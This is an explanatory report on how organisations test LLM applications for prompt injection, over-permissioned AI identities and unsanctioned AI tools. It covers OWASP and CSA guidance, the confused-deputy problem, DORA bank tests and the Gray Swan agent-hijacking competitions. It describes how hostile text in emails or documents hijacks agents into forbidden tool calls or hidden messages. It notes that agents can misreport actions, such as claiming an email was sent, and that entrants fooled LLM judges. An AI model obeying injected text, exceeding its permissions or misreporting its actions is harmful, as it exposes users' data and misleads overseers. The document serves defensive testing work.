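# Testing organisations against prompt injection, over-permissioned AI identities and unsanctioned AI tools

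## Security exercises and the three AI weaknesses they now test

Organisations test their security by permitting people to attack it within agreed limits and report what they managed to do. These testers usually target networks, websites and staff. Many organisations now also run software built around large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, which testers have begun to target too. These AI exercises test for three weaknesses: text that hijacks an AI application when the application reads it, accounts that give an AI application more access than its work requires, and AI tools that staff use without approval.

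### Four kinds of exercise

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and demonstrate exploitable flaws in a defined system. Three of the seven definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *penetration testing* add that the assessors work "under specific constraints", which in practice means an agreed list of targets and a deadline. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in guidance quoted on Ministry of Testing's page *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, compares the test to a financial audit. The finance team tracks money every day, and outside auditors check that its process works. On that view, a penetration test that finds many unexpected flaws mainly shows that the organisation's routine process for finding them is weak.

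A red-team exercise is an authorised simulated attack on a whole organisation. The testers pursue a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and the exercise tests detection and response as well as looking for technical flaws. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes an attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. The testers may target people as well as machines. The NIST control text on ATO Pathways, a compliance site, includes approaches by email, by telephone and in conversation.

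The European Central Bank runs one of the best-documented schemes, for banks and other financial firms. According to its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), penetration tests give a detailed picture of technical flaws, often in a single isolated system, but do not assess a targeted attack on an entire firm. A TIBER-EU test therefore runs against live systems without the defenders' knowledge, and only a small control team knows about it. The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and the test does not produce a pass or fail result. Because of the cost, tests are normally three years apart.

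In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work together and compare what the attackers did with what the defenders detected. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), the exercise takes place within ten weeks of the covert attack, and the two sides can examine flaws found, steps the attackers might have tried and scenarios that were too risky to run. The ECB does not accept it as a substitute for the covert phase. Defenders who know what is coming cannot show how they would have behaved without warning.

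The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) describes a tabletop exercise as a discussion in which a facilitator guides staff through their response to a hypothetical incident, using the organisation's current plans and procedures. The discussion can reveal that nobody understands a plan, but because it involves no live attack, it can't show whether the attack would have worked.

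AI does not yet fit well into this scheme. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compare the research literature on conventional red teams with that on AI red teams, which probe models for bad behaviour. All 99 AI papers recorded an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning or analysing the surrounding system for flaws. None of the 69 conventional papers recorded an attack on an AI component. The split is probably smaller in practice, since published papers are only a rough guide to what testers do for clients. Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of red team to merge, because a real attacker takes whichever route is weakest. Opponents reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software and that security habits could impose the wrong structure on a young field. The case for merging looks stronger for the weaknesses discussed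 here, because two of the three, excess permissions and unapproved tools, lie outside the model.

### What an LLM application consists of

An LLM application is built around a model, a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The rest of the application prepares the model's input or acts on its output. The operator, whoever builds or runs the application, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the software places before the user's text. Many applications also fetch documents from a company database or the web as they run, and add passages to the model's input. This is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (NIST, 2025). Tools are functions that the software can run, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or changing a file.

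An agent is an LLM application that can take actions through tools. It works in a loop in which the model writes text that names a tool and gives its inputs, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's input. When a tool needs access to a mailbox, for example, the software rather than the model logs in, using an account, token or key issued for the purpose. This credential is the AI identity. A mail server that receives a valid key carries out the request, whatever text led to it.

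Developers label each part of the input with a role. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The roles are ranked, so the operator's instructions should override the user's, and tool output should count only as information. But the model receives everything as one stream of tokens and has to learn in training which parts carry authority.

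### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Direct prompt injection is input typed by a user that makes the model depart from its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Unlike a direct attacker, an indirect attacker doesn't need access to the application, only control of something it will later read. NIST notes that the victim of many indirect attacks is the application's own user, who had made an ordinary request. The application may stop working properly, produce output that serves the attacker, or reveal private information.

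A jailbreak gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, a habit that Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", set out to correct. Under the definitions quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if that application joins its developer's trusted text to untrusted text from someone else.

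NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* does not fully separate jailbreaks from prompt injection. In a note on the report, Willison criticised the January 2024 edition for wrongly classifying jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks, but still describes attackers using a jailbreak to override a system prompt. The distinction matters when an organisation receives a test report because it affects who can fix the problem. The company that trained the model is largely responsible for what it refuses, while the organisation decides which documents and tools the application connects to.

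### The NCSC's argument about SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older flaw in websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the database may run part of that input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post the NCSC published in December 2025, David C argues that it is dangerous to assume the two flaws are the same. Security staff know SQL injection well, and many make this assumption.

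Parameterised queries fix the underlying cause of SQL injection. The program sends the database its command and the visitor's input separately, and the database never treats the input as a command, whatever it contains. This works because a database engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritise real instructions, mark untrusted passages or scan for known attacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have chosen an unsuitable use for an LLM.

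In laboratory work for *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when it is labelled as coming from someone else.

The argument is about guarantees, and models can still differ in how easy they are to hijack. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that entrants hijacked all 13 leading models at least once, but that the models differed sharply in how many attacks worked. David C also writes about "current" models, which leaves room for a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.

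### Permissions and the confused deputy

If nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to hostile text, the damage an attack can do depends heavily on what the model's account is allowed to do. A permission scope is the set of data and operations that an account, token or key gives access to, such as reading a calendar or deleting files. Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs, and an AI identity with more than that is over-permissioned.

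The danger is older than AI. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, from a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for optional debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

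Hardy could find no fault in the code as first written, but it became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was relying on for a given action. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so that users can pass on only the access they already have.

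David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could rebuild the compiler so that every request carried the right authority, but nothing inside a model reliably ties an action to the party whose text prompted it. The remaining option is to limit the model's authority, which ordinary software can do from outside the model. David C recommends dropping an LLM's privileges to those of any party whose information it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not let a random correspondent use its internal tools, so an LLM reading that correspondent's email should not be able to use them either.

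The rule is simple but restrictive, since email assistants are appealing largely because they can act on mail from outsiders. A looser guideline, the Rule of Two, which Willison has reproduced, lets an agent combine any two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three at once should not run without supervision.

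### Unsanctioned tools, and one example of all three weaknesses

Unsanctioned AI use, or shadow AI, is staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved or cannot see. It ranges from pasting a document into a public chatbot to connecting a private assistant to a work account. This can cause trouble even when no software is faulty, because the organisation has not checked the tool's permissions, collects no logs from it and does not include it in its list of systems. A penetration test covers a defined system, so its scope cannot include a tool the organisation does not know about. A red-team exercise has a wider scope and is more likely to find one.

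Suppose an assistant that summarises an employee's email reads a stranger's message containing planted instructions, and the injection works. If the assistant's account can open only that message and cannot send anything, the worst result is a false summary, which could still mislead the employee. If the account can search the whole mailbox and send mail, the stranger may obtain the employee's correspondence, an outcome that NIST gives as an example. If the account can also open the company's shared files, the loss also affects colleagues who have never used the assistant. The stranger's message and the model could be identical in every case. David C advises assuming that the damage can equal whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

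David C wants operators to record tool calls and, where possible, the model's full input and output, partly because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts can expose them early. If the employee adopted the assistant privately and approved its access with a few clicks, any such records probably sit with an outside supplier, and nobody at the company is monitoring them.

A penetration test of an approved assistant can establish whether a planted message changes its behaviour and what its account can access. A red-team exercise is needed to find out whether anyone notices, and a purple-team session to identify which warnings the defenders missed. For the private assistant, even a tabletop exercise could be useful if it reveals that none of the participants know how to revoke the tool's access.

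### Why one passed test proves little

Conventional software in the same state usually gives the same result when an input is repeated. LLM applications commonly choose each token partly at random, so an attack that fails once can succeed on a later attempt. CAISI measured this effect in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, using an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each. The model is long out of date, but the lesson about repetition still applies.

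If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5%, a tester who tries once will miss the weakness 95% of the time, while an attacker who tries 25 times has a 72% chance of getting through at least once. Even 25 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

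In practice, the chance of success varies from one attack to another. If each of CAISI's attacks had had the same 57% chance on every try, 25 tries would have raised the average success rate to nearly 100%. It reached only 80%, so some attacks must have kept failing when repeated while others succeeded within a few tries. Testers therefore need to state whether an attack success rate is the share of attempts that reached their goal or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did, because the same agent can look much safer on one measure than on the other.

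Repeating a test more often does not help if the tester is using the wrong attacks. Against the same model, CAISI raised the success rate from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with a new one developed for the purpose. Results also go out of date as new attacks appear and suppliers change the model an application uses. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to plan for this variation by running randomised tests under different conditions. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because a single success proves that the attack is possible. The tester needs to keep the logs, because the attack may not work again when the organisation asks to see it.

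## How published guidance builds an AI scenario

In security testing, a scenario is a planned attack with a starting point, a route and a goal. Much of the free advice on writing scenarios for LLM applications comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers generative AI in general and describes itself as an introductory primer. *AI security testing*, a chapter of the online reference maintained by a separate OWASP project, the AI Exchange, goes further into agents and document retrieval. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, worked with the AI Exchange on the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which covers only agents.

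This advice is voluntary and rests more on practitioners' judgement than on trials comparing testing methods. In the CSA guide, Huang (2025) warns that some of the tests are emerging practice rather than established standards.

### The planning steps

Planning begins with choosing a system and a harm. OWASP advises testers to start with applications that handle sensitive data, deal with customers or trigger business actions, and to leave low-risk ones, such as a program that only sorts text into categories, until later. The harm has to matter to whoever in the organisation is responsible for that risk. In an example from the OWASP AI Exchange, an attacker gets a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price. That could be a joke or a serious loss, depending partly on whether the quote is legally binding.

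OWASP also suggests that internal applications may be less risky than public ones. That is a poor guide to prompt injection, because an internal assistant that reads mail from strangers can be attacked by people who cannot log in to it. The AI Exchange has a better approach, in which the team starts by listing every route by which text can reach the model, including retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents, and only then begins testing.

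The plan then states where the attacker starts. In a black-box test, the testers know only what an outsider could learn. OWASP considers this unsuitable for some applications that are closely tied to a company's processes. It suggests giving the testers some inside information, or assuming that the attacker has already broken in and testing what happens next. For indirect prompt injection, the main question is which content an attacker could change unnoticed. The AI Exchange advises testers to use only the access a real attacker would have, such as the ability to edit a wiki page or comment on a support ticket. Otherwise, a test can produce an alarming result that depends on access no attacker could get.

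The testers and the organisation agree on limits before the test starts. OWASP's list of points to settle includes the approved tools, how testers handle data, who monitors the output, how to undo changes and what to do in an emergency. The plan should also name the systems and activities that are off limits. Most of these are only headings, so the organisation has to decide who can stop the test, how to reach that person and when they should stop it. If the test involves an agent, the plan also needs a quick way to cut off the agent's account, because closing the tester's chat window may not end a task already running.

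Success is harder to define in an AI test than in an ordinary penetration test. A tester who obtains an administrator's password has succeeded, but one odd answer in fifty may only be the model's normal variation. OWASP recommends setting thresholds in advance. It accepts that a single successful injection may be enough to show a vulnerability, and advises further attempts to check whether the result is repeatable.

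Under the AI Exchange's guidance, an application fails if the organisation cannot accept the severity of the harm, given how likely an attacker is to deliver the attack. An application can therefore pass even when an attack works, if the attack sets off an alert and staff would respond quickly enough. This is sensible in principle, but it makes it easy for an organisation that wants a pass to give itself one. The AI Exchange limits this by saying that testers should assume attackers already know the attacks in the test set, and should not dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they seldom saw it.

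Both OWASP projects tell testers to repeat each attack. OWASP gives the example of an input that succeeds after 15 attempts, which testers should flag as a potential vulnerability. Stopping after 15 failed attempts is unsafe, because by the calculation given earlier, that result is still compatible with an attack that works 18% of the time.

Repeated trials are useful only if the test resembles the real application. The AI Exchange calls for testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. Testers should send their inputs through the whole application, including its filters, rather than straight to the model. They should also confirm that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether an attacker defeated the control or it never worked. The test should also include harmless requests, because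 a filter that stops every attack is of little use if it also blocks half of the staff's ordinary email.

The report should give the steps that reproduce each finding, how often those steps worked, and what the team did not test. The AI Exchange advises setting a minimum level of coverage at the start, stating which parts of the system the team will test and how thoroughly, and then reporting every category the team did not reach. It states, "Coverage gaps are findings". Reporting these gaps is probably the most useful rule in the guidance, because a manager who reads a short list of flaws will otherwise tend to assume that everything else passed.

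OWASP's standard sequence of work includes a retest after the developers make their fixes, and the retest has its own report and debriefing. The AI Exchange adds that teams should rerun the tests regularly, and at least before each deployment, with an updated set of attacks. OWASP cautions against reading too much into a good score from an automated tool, since the model may fail tests that the tool doesn't include.

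OWASP has since produced a more detailed document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which its project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists with an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes a sequence of planning, attack, measurement of consequences and repair. One phase examines whether a compromise can outlast a single chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. In the final phase, testers pair every confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and developers add the attack to the automatic checks they run on each new version. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026. NeuralTrust sells products in this market and the manual's appendix includes one of its attack techniques, so its praise for the manual carries little weight.

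### OWASP's four layers

OWASP divides an AI application into four layers, each with its own checklist. The questions in the right-hand column apply the checklists to an email assistant of the kind described earlier.

| Layer | What testers examine | Question for an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's origin, its biases and the defences its developer trained into it | Does the model follow instructions that it finds inside a message? |
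| Implementation | The system prompt, the filters and the store of documents the application retrieves | Do the filters stop the message before the model reads it? |
| System | The other software, its suppliers and its links to the model | What can the assistant do with the company's other systems? |
| Runtime | How people, business processes and other AI components use the output | Does the employee notice anything wrong before approving an action? |

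The division helps an organisation decide where to fix a problem. If an application leaks personal data, for example, OWASP suggests that one team could retrain the model while another strengthens the software that detects personal data in its output. A company that rents its model from a supplier can usually do only the second. Much of the checklist for the model layer, which includes attempts to recover training data or the model's parameters, is more useful to the supplier than to its customers.

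In OWASP's guidance, a team spreads testing of the four layers over the life of the application, and results from one layer can guide the next. An attack that succeeds against the bare model becomes a test case for the finished application, where other software may block it. Some checks don't need the model. For example, writing bad examples by hand to test a content filter can be quicker than trying to get a model to produce them.

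Permissions span more than one layer. OWASP puts access controls on both its implementation and system checklists, and lists privilege escalation through business processes under runtime. A team that tests only one layer could therefore miss a large part of the problem. OWASP gives the example of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. According to OWASP, most of them exploited loose permissions on the company data that the assistant could search, rather than weaknesses in the model.

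### What the guidance adds for agents

The AI Exchange uses a different set of four layers for penetration tests of agents: the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure, and the communication between agents. A client told that a test covered "all four layers" should ask which set the tester used. OWASP's runtime layer includes the people who work with the application, whereas the AI Exchange treats human approval separately, as a subject for red-team exercises.

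The most important addition is a test of the controls on tool use that doesn't involve the model. The AI Exchange advises testers to send requests directly to the software that is supposed to enforce those controls. If a rule such as "never email customer records" exists only in the system prompt, nothing enforces it once an injection succeeds. Testing through the chat window could easily hide this, because the model might refuse a hundred times in a row and testers might mistake its refusals for an enforced control.

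Agents also work over longer periods than a simple chatbot. A model that resists an attack in one message may comply after ten or more, so the AI Exchange recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately. In a red-team exercise, testers pick a goal such as stealing data and pursue it across several sessions. They can also test the human reviewers, who may approve a bad request if it looks urgent or if they have already approved dozens that day. The AI Exchange ranks the results by how much the agent can do unsupervised, whether the compromise persists, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

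Huang groups tests of agents into 12 categories. Several concern what happens after the first mistake in an attack. "Impact chain and blast radius" covers how far damage spreads from one compromised agent and whether containment works. "Checker-out-of-the-loop" covers whether the person or program supervising an agent receives a usable warning in time to step in. "Untraceability" covers actions that nobody could later trace to an agent or to the person who set it to work. Other categories cover false information in an agent's memory or reference documents, the agent's suppliers, and attempts to exhaust its computing budget.

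Huang's guide leaves out risk ranking, detailed repairs and conventional application testing, and refers readers elsewhere for them. An organisation that followed only this guide would have a long list of weaknesses and no method for deciding which to fix first. Tools also lag behind the guidance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing program, has no built-in way to run an agent's tools or enforce its permissions, so any roles in its tests are simulated.

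### Labelling findings with MITRE ATLAS

Testers often describe the same attack in different words, which makes their reports hard to compare. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains two public catalogues that give each attack method a standard name and number. ATT&CK lists methods used against conventional computer systems, and ATLAS lists those used against AI. Both group methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage of an attack.

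Testers can use the catalogues before and after an attack. During planning, they compare a diagram of the application with the catalogue and pick the methods that could apply, a step NeuralTrust describes in its account of OWASP's new manual. Afterwards, they attach the matching label to each step of a successful attack. For the email assistant, the planted message would get an ATLAS label for prompt injection. If the attacker then used a stolen key to enter another system, that step could get an ATT&CK label. Defenders can look up both labels and check whether their monitoring covers those methods.

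In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. Cyber Security News reported that an appendix matches each risk to entries in ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE (MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses).

A label identifies the attack method but not how often the attack worked or how much damage it could do, so two findings with the same label may differ greatly in severity. Excess permission also fits poorly in a catalogue of attacks, because the flaw exists before anyone attacks. An employee pasting a confidential document into an unapproved chatbot fits even less well, because there may never be an attacker.

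### What testers need to establish

For prompt injection, testers need to establish whether hostile text can reach the model and whether the application then acts on it. The AI Exchange separates these questions for applications that retrieve documents. Testers add a marked document through the normal route, confirm that the application retrieves it, and only then examine the model's response. If they skip the retrieval check, they may conclude that the model resisted an instruction that never reached it.

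A finding consists of an unwanted action or disclosure and the rate at which it occurred. The AI Exchange favours evidence from the affected system, such as a record that a message was sent, over a scan of the model's output. The output can state that an email was sent when it was not, or omit one that was sent.

The safeguards conflict with the demand for realism. The preparation phase in the CSA guide includes isolated test environments, according to the summary page *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, while the AI Exchange calls for the same settings and permissions as in production. A copy of the application with the real settings and invented records would meet both requirements, but it would reveal less about the sensitive material in the company's actual files, which is often what the organisation most wants to know.

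For an over-permissioned AI identity, testers have to compare what the account can reach with what the task requires. Huang asks whether the system grants the agent access only for a specific task and only while the agent needs it, then removes that access afterwards. Testers also check whether the agent can connect to network addresses unrelated to its work. Where an application searches company documents, the AI Exchange advises querying the search index directly from different users' accounts to see whether each gets only the documents that user may read.

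Excess access is a finding even if no injection has succeeded. The AI Exchange counts a search test as failed if the index returns a document that the user has no right to see, even if the model doesn't use it. By then, the data has already crossed the boundary meant to protect it. Permission tests are easier to interpret than injection tests because access rules normally give the same result every time, so the tester doesn't need to report a success rate.

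However, they can be more dangerous to run. If a tester proves that an agent can delete records by making it delete real ones, the test has caused the harm it was meant to prevent. OWASP's rules on data handling, stakeholder permission and undoing changes therefore apply. The obvious precautions are dedicated test accounts, dummy records and an agreement that testers will stop once they have shown that access exists.

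The guidance covers unsanctioned AI use in much less detail. In its list of best practices, OWASP warns that an organisation without an established AI policy is likely to develop shadow AI, and recommends an inventory of LLM use that gives a "fair representation" of what is going on. It offers no procedure for testing this, no threshold for a finding and no rule for protecting staff data. None of Huang's 12 categories covers the subject. The AI Exchange's method starts from a known system, so it does not cover unknown tools.

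Some of the advice on permissions can fill the gap. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), Russel Van Tuyl, a vice president at the security company SpecterOps, recommends listing all of an organisation's non-human identities, with who or what created them and what they can access. He includes OAuth authorisations, the permissions users grant when they let one online service into their account on another. Reviewing these could reveal a private assistant an employee has connected to a work mailbox. It would not reveal text the same employee typed into a public chatbot through a browser, because that creates no new identity on the company's systems.

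A team that wants to test for shadow AI therefore has to write its own rules. It could count as a finding any tool in use that is missing from the inventory, or any outside service with unapproved access. It also has to decide how much of employees' browsing and messages it may inspect, and whether managers will learn who was involved. The closest OWASP comes to advice on this is a general heading on privacy. Employees would probably report their tools for the inventory more honestly if they were promised no punishment for what the exercise finds, although that decision belongs to the organisation's lawyers and managers as much as its testers.

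### Threat-led tests of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms, chosen by regulators, to undergo threat-led penetration tests. The scenarios in these tests imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm. The ECB's TIBER-EU framework gives firms a method for meeting the requirement. Each test must include at least three threat scenarios.

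Neither DORA nor TIBER-EU requires an AI scenario. DORA defines the scope by business function, so testers attack the live systems behind the services a firm has classed as critical or important. A bank's AI system is tested if it supports one of those services and the chosen scenario passes through it. An assistant that helps staff process payments could qualify, while one that drafts marketing copy probably would not.

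This approach keeps the rules from going out of date whenever the technology changes, but it could also leave AI out of the tests for years. Researchers base the scenarios on intelligence about what real attackers have done, and that record is much longer for stolen passwords and malicious attachments than for prompt injection. However, the technical standards under DORA allow a firm to base one scenario on a threat it expects in future. A bank whose AI assistant is connected to many other systems could reasonably use that scenario to test an indirect injection.

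Such a test would be unusually realistic. Twelve weeks is long enough for testers to plant content and wait for an assistant to read it. But a firm could change its model several times in the three years between tests, so the AI Exchange's advice to retest before each deployment suits AI applications better. A bank would need frequent small tests of the assistant as well as an occasional covert attack on the whole firm. Because the covert attack runs on live systems, testers can't use invented records as a precaution. Limits on what they may do and a procedure for stopping the test are therefore more important than in any other exercise described here.

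### Who should run the tests

Testers disagree about whether testing AI requires specialists. Huang assumes that a dedicated expert unit, which may include outsiders, should do the work. The reasoning is that agents act on their own, respond differently to identical inputs and communicate in free text that conventional security tools struggle to monitor. Their decisions are hard to trace, and they may reach a goal by a route their developers did not consider. On this account, someone trained to attack web servers would not know what to look for, and might mistake an agent's chance refusal for a working defence.

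OWASP recommends a broader team, and its list of essential skills includes machine learning, penetration testing, social science, ethics and technical writing. The list is broad partly because OWASP expects a red team to look for biased and offensive output, among other things. An organisation testing only for the three weaknesses discussed here could manage with fewer disciplines.

Van Tuyl takes nearly the opposite view to Huang. Most companies build applications around other companies' models instead of building their own. These applications are usually some version of a chatbot, connected to email, customer records and internal documents. Testers attack them much as they would any other system. They take over an identity, find out what it can access, move into the next system and continue until they reach their goal. Van Tuyl reports finding mostly old mistakes, because companies in a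 hurry to get value from AI stop asking whether an account needs all the access it has.

Van Tuyl makes a substantial concession to the specialists by granting that prompt injection is new and comparing it to social engineering (manipulating people) rather than to a conventional software bug. Testers therefore have to change their habits by logging everything, trying attacks repeatedly and recording the conditions in which an attack worked. Van Tuyl's account comes from an interview and gives no counts of clients or findings, and SpecterOps sells the kind of identity testing it recommends. The account is useful as an experienced tester's impression, but it can't establish how common each kind of flaw is.

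Sinha and colleagues also favour integration, but their reasons are more institutional. Conventional red teams have spent decades developing rules of engagement, methods for imitating particular attackers and procedures for reporting flaws to suppliers. AI red teams have few of these, and extending the existing ones would take less work than starting again. Security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, each of which had its own peculiarities.

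Some opponents of a merger want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate reward schemes for finding them. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI vulnerabilities are not different in kind from those in other software, even if AI systems are. They note that many AI flaws have no known fix, while developers can often repair ordinary software with a small code change, but that conventional security has unfixable flaws too. Engineers have never fully eliminated Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, or fully secured the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Instead, they block known attacks and add layers of defence. The same approach would treat prompt injection as a permanent class of weakness and each working attack as a separate instance to report.

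Sinha and colleagues also note that a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them, and that parts that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination. This is probably the strongest argument for integration where permissions are concerned.

An AI specialist with no access to the company's identity systems could show that a message hijacks an assistant, but not what the attacker would gain. A conventional tester might map every permission without discovering that a stranger's email can make the assistant use them.

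The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huang writes that much of readers' existing knowledge of networks, access control and software supply chains still applies. The AI Exchange, which helped to produce the CSA guide, asks for teams with both security and AI expertise and considers an integrated test more effective than either kind of test alone. For most organisations, the practical choice is probably to add one or two people who understand models to an existing security team. A company that trains its own models has more reason to set up a separate unit.

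*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the people and organisations around them. Some failures arise only from interactions between models, users and working conditions, so the paper calls for teams from several disciplines to examine a system's whole life, starting with the decision to build it. Model testing would continue as a smaller part of that work.

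A wider test, which also reviews how a company makes decisions, suits unsanctioned AI use better than a purely technical one. Testers can list the outside tools that have access to work accounts, but they have to ask employees why they preferred those tools to the approved ones. The wider test is harder to finish, however. A penetration test is useful because it has a defined target and a deadline, and a team that also has to review company decisions may end up with general observations that nobody can act on. The approach is also not entirely new, because conventional red teams already test staff and procedures to some extent.

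## Controlled competitions on prompt injection

A public competition invites hundreds or thousands of people to attack the same set of AI agents, pays them for successful attacks and records every attempt. In a penetration test, by comparison, a handful of people usually test one application for a few weeks. Two competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, have produced more than two million attempts in total. Their results are probably the best public evidence on how often prompt injection works when motivated people try it, although the success rates are easy to misread.

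### How a competition works

The organisers first write a fixed set of scenarios. Each one specifies the agent's task and tools, where an attacker can insert text, and which harmful outcome counts as a success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox, and succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The mailbox tools are simulated, so the attack does not affect real email.

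Entrants choose a scenario and a model, write an attack, see how the agent responds and try again. The organisers hide the models' names so that entrants can't single out one company's product. When an entrant believes an attack has worked, automatic judges check it. Ordinary software can check whether the agent made a forbidden tool call, but if success depends on what the agent wrote, the judge is usually another language model applying written criteria.

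Entrants can fool a judge of that kind too. In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan held in 2025, three models voted on each such case. Entrants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The appeals corrected only wrongful rejections, since entrants had no reason to appeal a win. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes successes that should not have counted. One required the agent to write a passage in a forbidden language, but it had only repeated a single word. Another required the agent to break a price law knowingly, but the entrant had misled it about the product. The paper gives examples but no error rate.

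### The 2025 challenge and its two averages

The challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

Zou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 5.7% for direct injection and 27.1% for indirect injection. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. Part of the gap may come from the scenarios, because the two kinds of attack often had different goals. In one direct scenario, the operator's instructions explicitly ban a medical assistant from looking up other patients. In one indirect scenario, a calendar assistant has a legitimate tool for deleting events, but its user hasn't asked it to delete any.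 The calendar assistant has no rule to break, so it has to identify where the request came from, which language models do badly.

The overall average success rate in the paper is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for each model, which add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, or 3.5%. No model's rate was above 6.5%, so no weighting of the models could produce 12.7%. The mix of direct and indirect attacks can't explain the difference either, because 3.5% is lower than the average for either category.

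Zou and colleagues do not say how they weighted their averages. The most likely explanation is that they calculated a success rate for each scenario, or for each pairing of a scenario and a model, and took an unweighted average of those rates. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed in one scenario and 10 of 1,000 succeed in a harder one. The rates are 30% and 1%, which average 15.5%, but only 40 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 3.6%. The rate across all attempts is lower because harder scenarios take more attempts. On this reading, 12.7% is the average rate across scenarios or pairings, and 3.5% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Alternatively, the paper's average may leave out attempts that entrants never submitted for judging.

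Neither figure measures what a skilled attacker can do in a month. According to Gray Swan, five entrants tied for first place with 924 "unique breaks" each. If a unique break is a distinct pairing of model and scenario, as the identical scores suggest, each of the five succeeded against 95% of the 968 possible pairs.

### The 2026 results

The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, dealt only with indirect injection. It had a smaller prize fund of $40,000.

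| | 2025 challenge | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44, direct and indirect | 41, indirect only |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
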